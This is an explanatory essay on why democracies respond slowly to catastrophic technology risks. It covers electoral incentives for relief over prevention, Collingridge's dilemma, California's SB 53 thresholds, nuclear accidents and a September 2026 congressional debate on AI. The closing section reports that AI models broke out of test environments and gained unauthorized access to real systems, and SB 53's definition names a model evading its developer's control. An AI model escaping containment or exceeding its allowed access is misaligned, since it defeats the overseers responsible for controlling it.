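# Why democracies struggle to govern catastrophic technology risks in time

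## What counts as a democratic failure on catastrophic risk

A catastrophic technology risk is a chance, usually small in any one year, that a technology will cause harm on the scale of mass deaths or lasting damage to society. The usual examples are nuclear war, a pandemic from an engineered pathogen and the loss of control over a very capable AI system. Climate change is gradual and far from improbable, but it shares some of the same politics and supplies much of the evidence. Critics argue that democratic governments respond to such risks too late or too weakly, or focus on the wrong thing. Whether they are right depends on what counts as failure. That is harder to judge for a rare disaster than for a flood or a recession, because in most years no disaster happens whether or not the government did its job.

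### Why these risks are politically hard

Societies mostly learn to manage harms by living through them. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) argues that rare catastrophes give little chance for such learning, and that psychological habits and political forces lead societies to neglect them. Andrew Leigh, an Australian government minister, said in a May 2026 lecture that his fellow economists are comfortable with recessions, floods and wars, after which a country rebuilds, but have largely ignored events that would leave nobody to rebuild (Australian Treasury, 2026).

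The victims are also hard to organize. Parson writes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the benefits of new technologies are typically concrete, immediate and limited to particular people or firms, while the harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and collective. The people who would die in a pandemic twenty years from now don't know who they are, whereas a company knows if it stands to lose money from a safety rule.

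Successful prevention also leaves no visible result. After the reactor failures at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011, projected radiation deaths among the public rounded to zero, and Parson credits the aggressive evacuation of nearby communities. About fifty ill and elderly people died in the disruption. Observers can count those deaths but can't identify anyone the evacuation saved, and voters tend to give officials little credit for harm that didn't happen.

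Preventing rare catastrophes fits badly with the electoral calendar. Suppose a technology carries a 0.1% chance each year of killing ten million people, for an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* puts US road deaths at about 41,000 a year, roughly four times as many. But road deaths happen every year, while the catastrophe has only about a 0.4% chance of happening in a given four-year term, or about one term in 250. A law that cut the risk by a tenth would save 1,000 lives a year in expectation, but it would change what actually happens in only about one term in 2,500, and in the rest voters would see only its cost.

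### Kinds of failure, and a test for them

The plainest way for governments to fail on these risks is inaction, when officials know of a serious risk, could reduce it at reasonable cost, and do nothing. Another is delay, when they act later than the evidence warranted. Parson notes that scientists had confirmed the potential importance of the warming mechanism two to three decades before climate change reached the policy agenda.

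Dilution is the weakening of a bill's duties, scope or penalties between its introduction and its enactment or enforcement. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists several examples from Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the state's 2025 law on advanced AI. To address opponents' concerns, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million.

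Misdirection is regulating the wrong thing, or drawing the boundary so badly that the risky activity moves outside it. Parson's example is legislators' attempt to ban cloning and stem-cell research, which researchers got around with small technical advances. Overreaction, the opposite of neglect, means imposing controls that are more burdensome than the risk warrants or that push people toward something worse. Parson cites an estimate that pollution from US coal plants killed 13,200 people in 2010. The 1986 Chernobyl accident, the worst in civilian nuclear power, is projected to cause about 4,000 deaths in the long run, though such projections vary widely. A reactor safety rule so strict that coal plants keep running in place of reactors could cause more deaths than it prevents.

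Outcomes alone are not enough to tell which of these has occurred. In the example above, a government that ignores the risk completely will still avoid disaster in 249 terms out of 250, while a government that does everything sensible may still be in office when disaster comes. A fairer test is to judge the decision by what lawmakers and officials knew at the time, the downsides of acting, and whether a better measure was available.

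Knowledge is the hardest part to assess, because the probability of an unprecedented event can't be calculated from past frequencies. *Democratising Risk*, a chapter on how scholars study human extinction and global catastrophe, calls on them to state their moral and empirical assumptions openly and to democratize their judgments. A legislature has not necessarily failed if it discounts a contested expert estimate, but it has less excuse if it never asked for an estimate.

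Shulman and Thornley compare the cost of a US package to reduce catastrophic risk with the value of the American lives it would save. They start from published guesses, mainly by the philosopher Toby Ord, which together imply at least a 17% chance that nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI will kill five billion people or more over the next century. Their proposed ten-year package includes prototype vaccines, pathogen monitoring and AI safety research, and would cost under $400 billion. They suppose that it would lower the risk over the decade by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies value small reductions in the risk of death by what people will pay for them. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million per life saved, with a range starting at about $7 million. At the low figure, the package is worth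 at least $646 billion, even with a steep 7% annual discount rate and the assumption that its benefits arrive only after ten years.

The package therefore passes the cost-benefit test if it does reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The two philosophers defend that figure as modest, but it is a judgment rather than a measurement. On the same conservative assumptions, the package would not pay for itself if the true reduction were below about 0.06 points. Their pandemic argument is stronger because it doesn't rely on forecasting an unprecedented event. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, and one estimate puts COVID-19's cost to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the 1% yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than their proposed pandemic measures cost.

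A democracy also does not fail when it declines to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. Shulman and Thornley reject such policies, arguing that no democratic government could adopt them and keep its voters. Defeating a bad bill is not a failure either, unless lawmakers then fail to pass a better one.

### The Collingridge dilemma

*The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes a "dilemma of control." A technology is easy to steer early on, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify steering it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow," a line that Genus and Stirling quote from the book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. This is partly political, because a technology's effects show up only once people have built it, sold it and arranged their lives around it, and by then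 firms, workers and customers have reasons to resist change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the same problem in AI an "evidence dilemma," because early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

Taken literally, the dilemma would excuse any government at any time, but Parson checked it against some forty years of cases and found the extreme version false. Many new technologies do harm in well-understood ways, such as through pollutants from combustion, so regulators can anticipate it. Nobody can fully analyze the rare failures of nuclear power and aviation in advance, but strong control made up for that limited knowledge. The risk was concentrated in a limited number of facilities with competent operators, engineers could add layers of backup, and almost nobody opposed strict safety in principle. Parson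 concedes that a few decades with few deaths do not prove that a rare risk is under control.

Parson places AI in a harder group, alongside synthetic biology and climate engineering. Each of these loosely defined fields includes many activities with very different risks, so rules easily cover too much or too little. He wrote before today's general-purpose models existed, and lawmakers have since tried to set the boundary with numerical thresholds.

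Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct and technical systems that keep options open, such as many small units instead of a few huge ones. He did not think better prediction would solve the problem. Parson likewise wants controls that regulators can tighten or loosen as they learn, though he admits that this moves some power from elected bodies to technical ones. In AI, an easy step of this kind is to require developers to report what they find. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, favors reporting systems that generate evidence. A government that knows too little to justify a ban can often still justify a reporting requirement, so lack of knowledge is a weaker excuse for early inaction than it seems.

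### The case for slow deliberation

Still, a defeated bill may have deserved defeat. Its sponsors may have overestimated the risk, drawn the scope badly or overlooked a burden on people they had not consulted. Hearings, amendments, a second chamber and a possible veto all give someone the chance to notice such mistakes. Jehn (2024) argues in *Democratic Resilience* that features such as checks and balances, public debate and transfers of power make democracies look slow but let them deliberate and change course, which he thinks authoritarian governments do worse. One of his examples is New Zealand's national risk assessment, which people outside government could not correct while it was classified and which drew harsh criticism once it was public.

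The argument justifies time that people spend examining a proposal, but it does much less to justify leaving a bill for a year without a hearing. Some evidence also suggests that deliberation does not always make people more cautious about regulating. Jehn cites a 2023 study by Lage and colleagues of citizens' assemblies on climate policy in the European Union, in which representative groups of citizens heard evidence and debated it at length. Their recommendations were generally stricter than their governments' policies. This is suggestive at best, since assembly members do not have to fund or enforce what they recommend, but it makes it harder to assume that every slow legislature is being careful.

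Correction also requires that people survive the error in good enough shape to correct it. In Parson's account of car pollution, millions of dirty cars went on the road before regulators cleaned them up, and the delay turned out to be tolerable. He counts this as a success only where the environment can withstand the damage in the meantime without sudden or irreversible collapse. Slow regulation is easier to defend for harms that grow visibly than for a pathogen that spreads worldwide in weeks.

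### How a US bill becomes law

In the United States, a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, and the chamber refers it to the committee that covers the subject. *Legislative Process*, a guide from Steve Scalise's office, explains that most bills die there because the committee takes no further action. Party leaders plan and coordinate most of what Congress does with the rest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). A simple majority can pass a bill in the House, but because of the filibuster, most bills in the Senate need 60 of 100 votes to end debate and reach a final vote, so 41 senators can block them. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then signs or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

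A bill's failure at one of these stages is weak evidence about its merits, because the committee may have found a real flaw or its chair may never have scheduled a hearing.

The filibuster is a Senate practice and not part of the Constitution, so a majority of senators could end it. Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) reports that in August 2026 President Trump was pressing Senate Republicans to end it so they could pass a voter ID bill, and some resisted. By December, Democrats were weighing five approaches to changing it. According to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026), Trump's veto could keep even the most sweeping change from having any effect until 2029.

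States have their own legislatures, and governors with vetoes, so they can act when Congress does not. Congress can override state laws, which is called preemption, but it is doubtful that the executive branch can do so alone. In December 2025 the White House directed the Federal Communications Commission to begin considering a federal reporting standard for AI that would displace state laws. The law firm Crowell & Moring questions whether such a standard would survive in court without clear authorization from Congress (*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026).

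### What the law means by frontier AI

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers instead use the amount of computing that went into training a model. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois use the same computing threshold, Crowell & Moring report, while the European Union's is ten times lower. A recent federal order creating a voluntary scheme lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are covered.

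SB 53 sets a far lower bar for catastrophic risk than the ten million deaths in the example above. Its definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

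A fixed computing threshold becomes outdated quickly. Only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations in July 2026, but Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, by which time the threshold will no longer distinguish the most advanced models. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Lawmakers removed that power when they narrowed the bill and cut the audits. Instead, starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature, which would have to pass another bill to adopt them.

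## Why elections reward relief more than prevention

Politicians seeking re-election have reason to favor whatever voters will notice before the next vote. They have less reason to favor prevention, because it costs money or loses votes now, most of its benefit comes later, and nobody sees the disasters it prevents.

### The incumbent's choice

Suppose a governor is deciding whether to build a $100 million levee. Each year there is a 5% chance of a flood that would do $1 billion of damage, and the levee would stop it. On average the levee would save $50 million a year, or $1.5 billion over a thirty-year life, so it is well worth building. But the next election is three years away, and the expected saving by then is only $150 million. There is also about an 86% chance that no flood will come before the election, in which case voters will have paid for the levee without seeing it prevent any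 damage.

Suppose the levee costs C and is expected to save S over its whole life, including E before the election. Suppose also that voters credit the governor with a share v of E, and that a dollar of cost loses her as many votes as a dollar of credited saving wins. The public gains from the levee if S is greater than C, but a governor who cares only about re-election builds it only if vE is greater than C. She therefore underinvests whenever vE < C < S. With these numbers, she builds only if voters credit her with more than two-thirds of the early saving. If they credit her with half, she does not build, because the credited saving is $75 million and the cost is $100 million.

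The chance to provide relief can further weaken her incentive to build the levee. If she skips it and the flood comes, she can hand out aid, and voters may thank her for it. Let R be the credit she expects for the aid, minus any blame for the flood. She then builds only if vE is greater than C + R.

The model leaves out that politicians also care about their consciences and their parties' reputations, but the temptation it describes is familiar. David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, reportedly said in 1981 that he saw no reason to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem in 2010," referring to the future funding of Social Security. The political theorist Simon Caney recounts the remark in *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*.

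### What voters rewarded in US elections

The best-known evidence on how much credit voters give for disaster relief and preparedness comes from Healy and Malhotra (2009). *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* combines data on disaster damage, federal spending and votes in all 3,141 US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It measures federal spending in each county over the three years before an election. Relief included compensation for lost crops and grants to families, while preparedness included flood control, earthquake planning and training for firefighters.

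They then estimated how each kind of spending affected the vote share of the president's party. County and year fixed effects controlled for anything constant about a county, such as its usual politics or its exposure to hurricanes, and for anything that affected the whole country in a given year, such as a recession. The regressions therefore tested whether the president's party did unusually well in counties that had recently received unusually large amounts of money.

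Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the incumbent party's vote share, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Healy and Malhotra also rejected the hypothesis that the two kinds of spending had the same effect.

Federal spending also favored relief. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness. Each additional percentage point of a county's vote for the president's party at the previous election was associated with 1.8% more relief spending, but preparedness spending showed no such pattern.

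Healy and Malhotra estimated what this neglect costs by comparing each county's disaster damage with its preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. An extra dollar of preparedness reduced damage by about $7.37 in a single later cycle. Over all future cycles, it saved a total of about $15, assuming 4% interest and 6% annual wear on the investment, which together make each four-year cycle's saving worth about a third less than the one before. By that estimate, spending one more dollar per American on preparedness, about $291 million in all, would have left the public about $4 billion better off.

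These figures are imprecise. The standard error implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the $7.37 estimate, all of it above the break-even point of $1. The estimate is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and the next project in line may be less valuable. The saving comes in the cycle after the spending, too late for the election at which voters could have rewarded it.

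### Five explanations

Healy and Malhotra considered five reasons why voters might reward relief and not preparedness. One is that relief often arrives as a check, while preparedness mostly pays for things that a whole community shares. The evidence on relief fits this explanation well, since voters rewarded payments to individuals but not collective relief, such as grants for clearing debris. The evidence on preparedness was inconclusive because only 0.4% of that spending went to individuals.

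Another explanation is that voters don't see preparedness, partly because journalists would rather cover a rescue than a drainage project. If so, large projects should have won more votes than small ones, but they did not. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, however, so they could not rule out that a lack of coverage keeps voters from noticing preparedness. Federal preparedness spending never reached $2 per person over three years, apart from a burst of firefighting grants after the September 11 attacks, and few voters could have noticed sums that small without news coverage.

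Voters may also credit the wrong administration if a project takes years to finish. But projects that began and ended within one presidential term earned no more votes than the rest. Voters also did not seem to have short memories, since spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. However, that test covers only past spending, and voters who remember a relief check from three years ago can still care little about a flood ten years from now.

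The last explanation is that voters can't tell how bad a disaster would have been without preparation. Healy and Malhotra didn't report testing this explanation, though it may matter most for catastrophic risks.

They also described a case in which prevention may have won votes. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran a program called Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democratic vote held up about 1.9 points better in those counties than elsewhere. FEMA chose the communities, so something else about them may explain the gap. The Bush administration canceled the program in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. Observers credited the program with limiting the damage from that earthquake.

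### Are voters shortsighted, or do politicians misread them?

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure," but election results alone can't show that. A voter who values levees but never hears about them will vote just like one who doesn't care, and researchers can tell them apart only by asking people.

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who had lived through a disaster did not put more into preparedness, whether their experience was measured by their own accounts or by county records of damage and injuries. Patience predicted the answers better. The most patient respondents gave about $2 million more to preparedness than the least patient, a small difference but one that suggests time horizons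 matter.

Information had a larger effect. Bechtel and Mannino told a randomly chosen group that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This raised the average amount for preparedness by about $5 million, from a baseline of $44 million. The effect was similar among supporters of different parties.

The median respondent who received no such information allocated 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is less than half, but they also report that the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness from 1985 to 2010, which puts the actual share for preparedness near 3%. Compared with that, the public looks strongly in favor of prevention.

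Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, also interpret the 48% this way, and their own surveys support that interpretation. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69% said the government should prioritize prevention and 20% said relief. Majorities chose prevention even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government. Support for prevention fell somewhat after respondents read arguments for relief, but support for relief fell by a similar amount after they read arguments for prevention.

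Gilens and colleagues also asked people how likely they would be to re-elect a governor who had or had not increased spending on prevention and on relief. They told respondents that the governor had paid for any increase by raising taxes and cutting other programs. Increasing prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. It raised the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief spending.

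People may give sensible-sounding answers in a survey but vote differently, so Gilens and colleagues examined eleven general-election referendums on disaster preparedness that state legislatures had put on the ballot since 1990. Voters approved nine of them, or 82%, compared with 75% of such referendums in general. The sample is small, and some of the votes followed a disaster. *Prevention or relief* (2026), a smaller experiment, used a fictional town facing a flood. Participants did not support relief more than prevention, and they favored prevention when the townspeople had been uncooperative with government policies.

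These results don't contradict the election data. The surveys tell people exactly what the governor did about prevention, but in a real election hardly anyone tells voters this. In the model's terms, v can be close to zero because voters are unaware of the benefit, even if they would value it highly. Elections may therefore fail to reward prevention because voters lack information about it.

If voters would reward prevention once they heard about it, an ambitious governor should be telling them about it. One possible reason governors don't is that politicians don't know voters would reward it. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022), a survey experiment covering the public and state legislators, found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. Respondents were shown what their state spent on each, and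 on average they wanted it to spend about six times as much on both, according to Gilens and colleagues. Legislators were open to spending more on preparedness, but they wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. They also reported being less responsive to attentive voters' views on preparedness than on relief.

Legislators may have better reasons for caution than this suggests. People waiting for relief call their representatives, while the people a levee would later protect mostly don't. Gilens and colleagues themselves suggest that officials respond more to small, vocal groups than to the wider public. Their hypothetical governor also faced no opponent running advertisements about the tax increase. Short, one of the three, says in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that officials should feel "emboldened." He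 expects little backlash if the spending isn't wasteful, the project is bipartisan and officials explain the need for it, but those conditions are hard to meet in American politics.

On balance, the evidence suggests that voters are more likely to be poorly informed about prevention than indifferent to it, and that politicians underestimate them. It does not show that a real incumbent would gain votes by raising taxes to pay for prevention.

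### Risks without precedent

Floods are an easy case because they recur. Officials can estimate the chance of the next one, and voters can picture it. Bechtel and Mannino could point to Hurricane Katrina. Anderson and her colleagues found that information about past losses could build support for preparedness without forecasts of future losses. There is no record of past losses from an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control.

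The governor also has less incentive to prevent a rarer flood, even if it would do proportionally more damage. Suppose the flood had a 0.1% chance of happening each year instead of 5%, but would do $50 billion of damage instead of $1 billion. The levee would still save $50 million a year on average. But voters can only remove her once, and losing office after the larger flood would not be fifty times worse for her, so the greater damage gives her little extra reason to build the levee.

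It is less clear how the public thinks about such events. Gilens and colleagues found nearly as much support for preventing public health disasters as for preventing natural ones, but they asked in 2023, when memories of COVID-19 were fresh. They also point out that Americans support defense spending, which likewise prepares for uncertain threats and brings few visible benefits in peacetime. So voters will pay for protection against something that hasn't happened, at least when they find the threat believable. They may not find extinction risks believable. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) cites a study by Bruce Tonn suggesting that people don't expect any such risk to materialize within 500 years.

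In one respect, safety rules for laboratories or AI developers are politically easier than levees, because most of their cost falls on the organizations they regulate rather than on taxpayers. A politician may lose few votes by supporting such a rule, though those organizations may strongly oppose it.

### What policymakers report

In late 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology. They included officials from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and people from companies and civil society. The researchers started with trusted contacts, asked them to suggest others, and don't claim that the group is representative.

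Most thought existing arrangements were inadequate, and several thought governments would improve them only after a disaster. In late 2019, shortly before COVID-19 arrived, one senior adviser said the world would probably treat pandemics as the United States had treated terrorism before September 11. After something happened, it would be obvious that governments should have taken the threat more seriously, but it would be too late.

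Some of what they described resembles the levee model. An epidemiologist who had advised governments said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because others treat emergencies as unpredictable exceptions. A health security specialist described asking a finance ministry for preparedness money without a standard definition of preparedness or a figure for its return.

But several interviewees disagreed that incentives explain everything. One compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs," who have no time to think beyond the next task. On this view, long-term risks are often neglected simply because nobody gets around to them. The same inattention can also make them easy to advance. One interviewee had persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress to change a few words in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to ethics research on a catastrophic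 risk. The member, he said, didn't really care about the issue or understand it. Quiet changes like this avoid the electoral problem but are unlikely to work for a rule that a powerful industry is watching.

### Institutions for future generations

Several governments have tried to get politicians to plan further ahead by creating bodies to represent people who can't yet vote. Based on the model, such a body could help by making prevention more visible, which raises v, or by having the power to penalize officials who neglect prevention. Without either, it depends on politicians choosing to listen.

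Many of these bodies have not lasted. Their main beneficiaries are not yet born, so they have few voters to defend them. Caney lists Israel's Commission for Future Generations, which existed from 2001 to 2006, and Britain's Sustainable Development Commission, which the government closed in 2011 after eleven years. Hungary created a parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2008, but a new governing party abolished the post in 2011 and gave the job to a deputy of another commissioner.

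Finland's parliament created its Committee for the Future in 1993, and it has lasted much longer than similar bodies. That is an achievement, but it does not show that the committee has changed a budget or a law.

Wales has gone further and written the idea into law. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 aims to make public bodies meet present needs without harming future people's ability to meet theirs. It also created a Future Generations Commissioner to argue for those people's interests. The Act requires Welsh ministers to publish a report on future trends within twelve months of each election, as the Commissioner explains in *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026). Each new government therefore gets long-term information early in its term, when the next election is furthest away.

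The effect on decisions has been weaker. In March 2026, a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, reported on the Act's first decade and found that implementation had been too slow and that public bodies were still putting short-term budget pressures first, according to the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026). Public awareness of the Act was still low, and the Act lacked the power to hold those bodies to account. Health spending is an example. In a 2025 report, the Commissioner complained that funding for prevention had fallen while hospitals struggled with acute care, and called this "an act of collective self-sabotage," as the BBC reported in *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*.

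Wales might have done even less for the long term without the Act, though this can't be tested directly. But the Act has not made prevention much more visible to voters, and officials who neglect it face little penalty. Mick Antoniw, a former counsel general who had scrutinized the original bill, warned the committee that the Act risked becoming a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise," the Caerphilly Observer reported. The committee wants the Welsh government to reform the Act before the 2030 Senedd election.

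## How disasters and surges of attention drive regulation

Voters rarely reward prevention, partly because they rarely hear about it. A disaster or a sudden public alarm can change that within days, giving politicians a reason to act. Political scientists broadly agree that attention comes in bursts, but they disagree about the lasting effects.

### Downs's five stages

The economist Anthony Downs described the pattern in *Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 essay about environmental politics. In the first stage of his issue-attention cycle, a serious problem alarms some experts, but the public takes little notice. In the second, a dramatic event suddenly makes the public aware of the problem. People are alarmed but confident that society can solve it quickly if it tries.

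The third stage begins when people learn what a solution would cost, and that the problem comes partly from things they like. Air pollution, for instance, comes partly from driving. In the fourth stage interest declines, because some people are discouraged, some feel threatened by the remedy and others are bored. By then another issue is usually entering its second stage. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional attention, though agencies and programs created during the surge may keep working on it.

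Downs expected an issue to follow this course if most people don't suffer from the problem day to day, its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it isn't exciting enough to stay in the news. Catastrophic technology risks clearly meet the first two conditions, but it is less certain that they meet the third. An AI system escaping human control is a more exciting story than smog, but it is hard for journalists to keep covering something that hasn't happened.

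### Windows, focusing events and sudden jumps

For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transportation policy in Washington. He concluded that problems, proposals and the political will to act develop largely separately. A law becomes possible in the short period when all three come together, which he called a policy window. Advocates keep their favorite proposals ready, sometimes for years, and attach them to whatever problem gets attention. Some windows open on schedule, such as when a law is due for renewal, and others open without warning. On this account, a surge of alarm doesn't lead to a law if no workable proposal exists or if the people in power don't want one.

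In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that the effect of these focusing events, sudden and harmful events that often open policy windows, depended heavily on who was organized to use them. After earthquakes, a community of scientists and engineers pressed Congress to reduce future damage. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and Congress mostly discussed relief.

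In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied policy over long periods and found that policy on an issue tends to change little for years and then change sharply. During the stable years, a small group of officials, committees and firms controls the issue and presents it in a favorable light. Critics eventually find a new way to describe the issue and a new place to challenge the policy, such as a court or another committee. Growing attention then attracts more attention, and the group can quickly lose control.

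These accounts differ most sharply on what remains after the public loses interest. Downs expected most surges of attention to end in disappointment, even if some programs survived. Baumgartner and Jones thought the surviving institutions were the main result, because they can shape policy for decades afterward. The accounts also differ on how much the event itself matters. Birkland's work suggests watching what happens after an accident, while Baumgartner and Jones would look for a shift that began years earlier.

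### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the reactor's core melted, but the containment building held in most of the radioactive material. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates that the two million people nearby received an average radiation dose smaller than a chest X-ray's.

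The accident changed safety practice quickly. A commission appointed by President Carter reported that October and criticized the regulator, the plant's operator and staff training. The NRC tightened its requirements for operator training, control rooms and emergency planning, and put more resident inspectors at plants. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share lessons.

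The NRC could do most of this under its existing powers. Carter's commission also recommended replacing the agency's five commissioners with a single administrator. That would have required changing the agency's legal structure, and it never happened.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island sped up a decline in nuclear power that was already under way, which makes it weaker evidence that a single event can bring down an industry. Baumgartner and Jones, who used nuclear power as one of their main cases, found that press coverage had turned negative years before the accident. Congress had already broken up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Orders for new reactors had collapsed, and utilities eventually canceled almost every reactor they had ordered after 1973. This history fits Baumgartner and Jones's account better than a simple story of shock and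 response.

### Fukushima and Germany's exit from nuclear power

Germany reversed its policy faster. A center-left government had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, but in late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. Days after the Fukushima accident began on March 11, 2011, Merkel suspended the extension and ordered the oldest reactors to shut down for three months. On March 27 her party lost power in the state of Baden-Württemberg after nearly six decades, and the Greens took the premiership. By the end of June, parliament had voted to close eight reactors permanently and the other nine by the end of 2022. An energy crisis delayed the last three closures until April 2023.

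All three of Kingdon's conditions were present. The accident supplied the problem, the 2002 law supplied a proposal, and the state election gave politicians a strong reason to act. The accident alone does not explain the decision, because Britain's government studied the same disaster and kept its plans for new reactors.

Germany's nuclear exit was costly. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha compared how German power plants ran after 2011 with an estimate of how they would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. Their 2019 working paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly from roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year caused by air pollution. The published 2022 version, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8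 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

If the closures caused 1,100 deaths a year, they would have had to prevent an accident as deadly as Chernobyl, with its projected 4,000 deaths, about every four years to save as many lives as they took. That comparison leaves out evacuations, contaminated land and nuclear waste. The estimate of 1,100 deaths also depends on how dangerous researchers assume small increases in pollution to be, and on what would otherwise have replaced the reactors. But the gap is probably too large for these uncertainties to close.

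Defenders of Germany's nuclear exit can fairly say that it restored an earlier democratic decision and was not simply panic. Closing reactors before coal plants is harder to defend, and looks like overreaction given what officials knew at the time. Germany's own Reactor Safety Commission reported in May 2011 that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power, and the harm from coal smoke was well known.

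### September 2026 in the US Congress

In the summer of 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. A surge of attention to AI began on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, wrote on the social platform X that the companies were racing toward superintelligence and "gambling with our lives." His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ABC13 Houston's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

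Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him that AI could cause human extinction. On Wednesday, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress. By Friday, dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had asked for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Their proposals included a select committee, a required "kill switch" and a ban on superintelligence. But the House had only four working days left before a six-week recess that would last until after the November midterms.

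The Senate looked more promising at first. A bipartisan group was already negotiating a safety bill, and on September 10, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that the group might introduce it the following week. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) reported that the negotiators were again disagreeing about how far the bill should go.

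House Speaker Mike Johnson said on Sunday, September 13, that Congress should "not smother American innovation." The next day, President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He was rejecting requests from the industry as well as its critics. Sloan and Jalonick (2026) reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Elon Musk of xAI had all called for more government oversight.

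On Tuesday, September 15, Johnson said the companies could "self-police" and warned that the United States would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, who was working on the bipartisan bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, wasn't sure it would get "any traction." His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect any AI measure to get a vote. Several senators said Republicans did not discuss AI in depth at their policy lunch that day, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Meanwhile, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to test advanced models.

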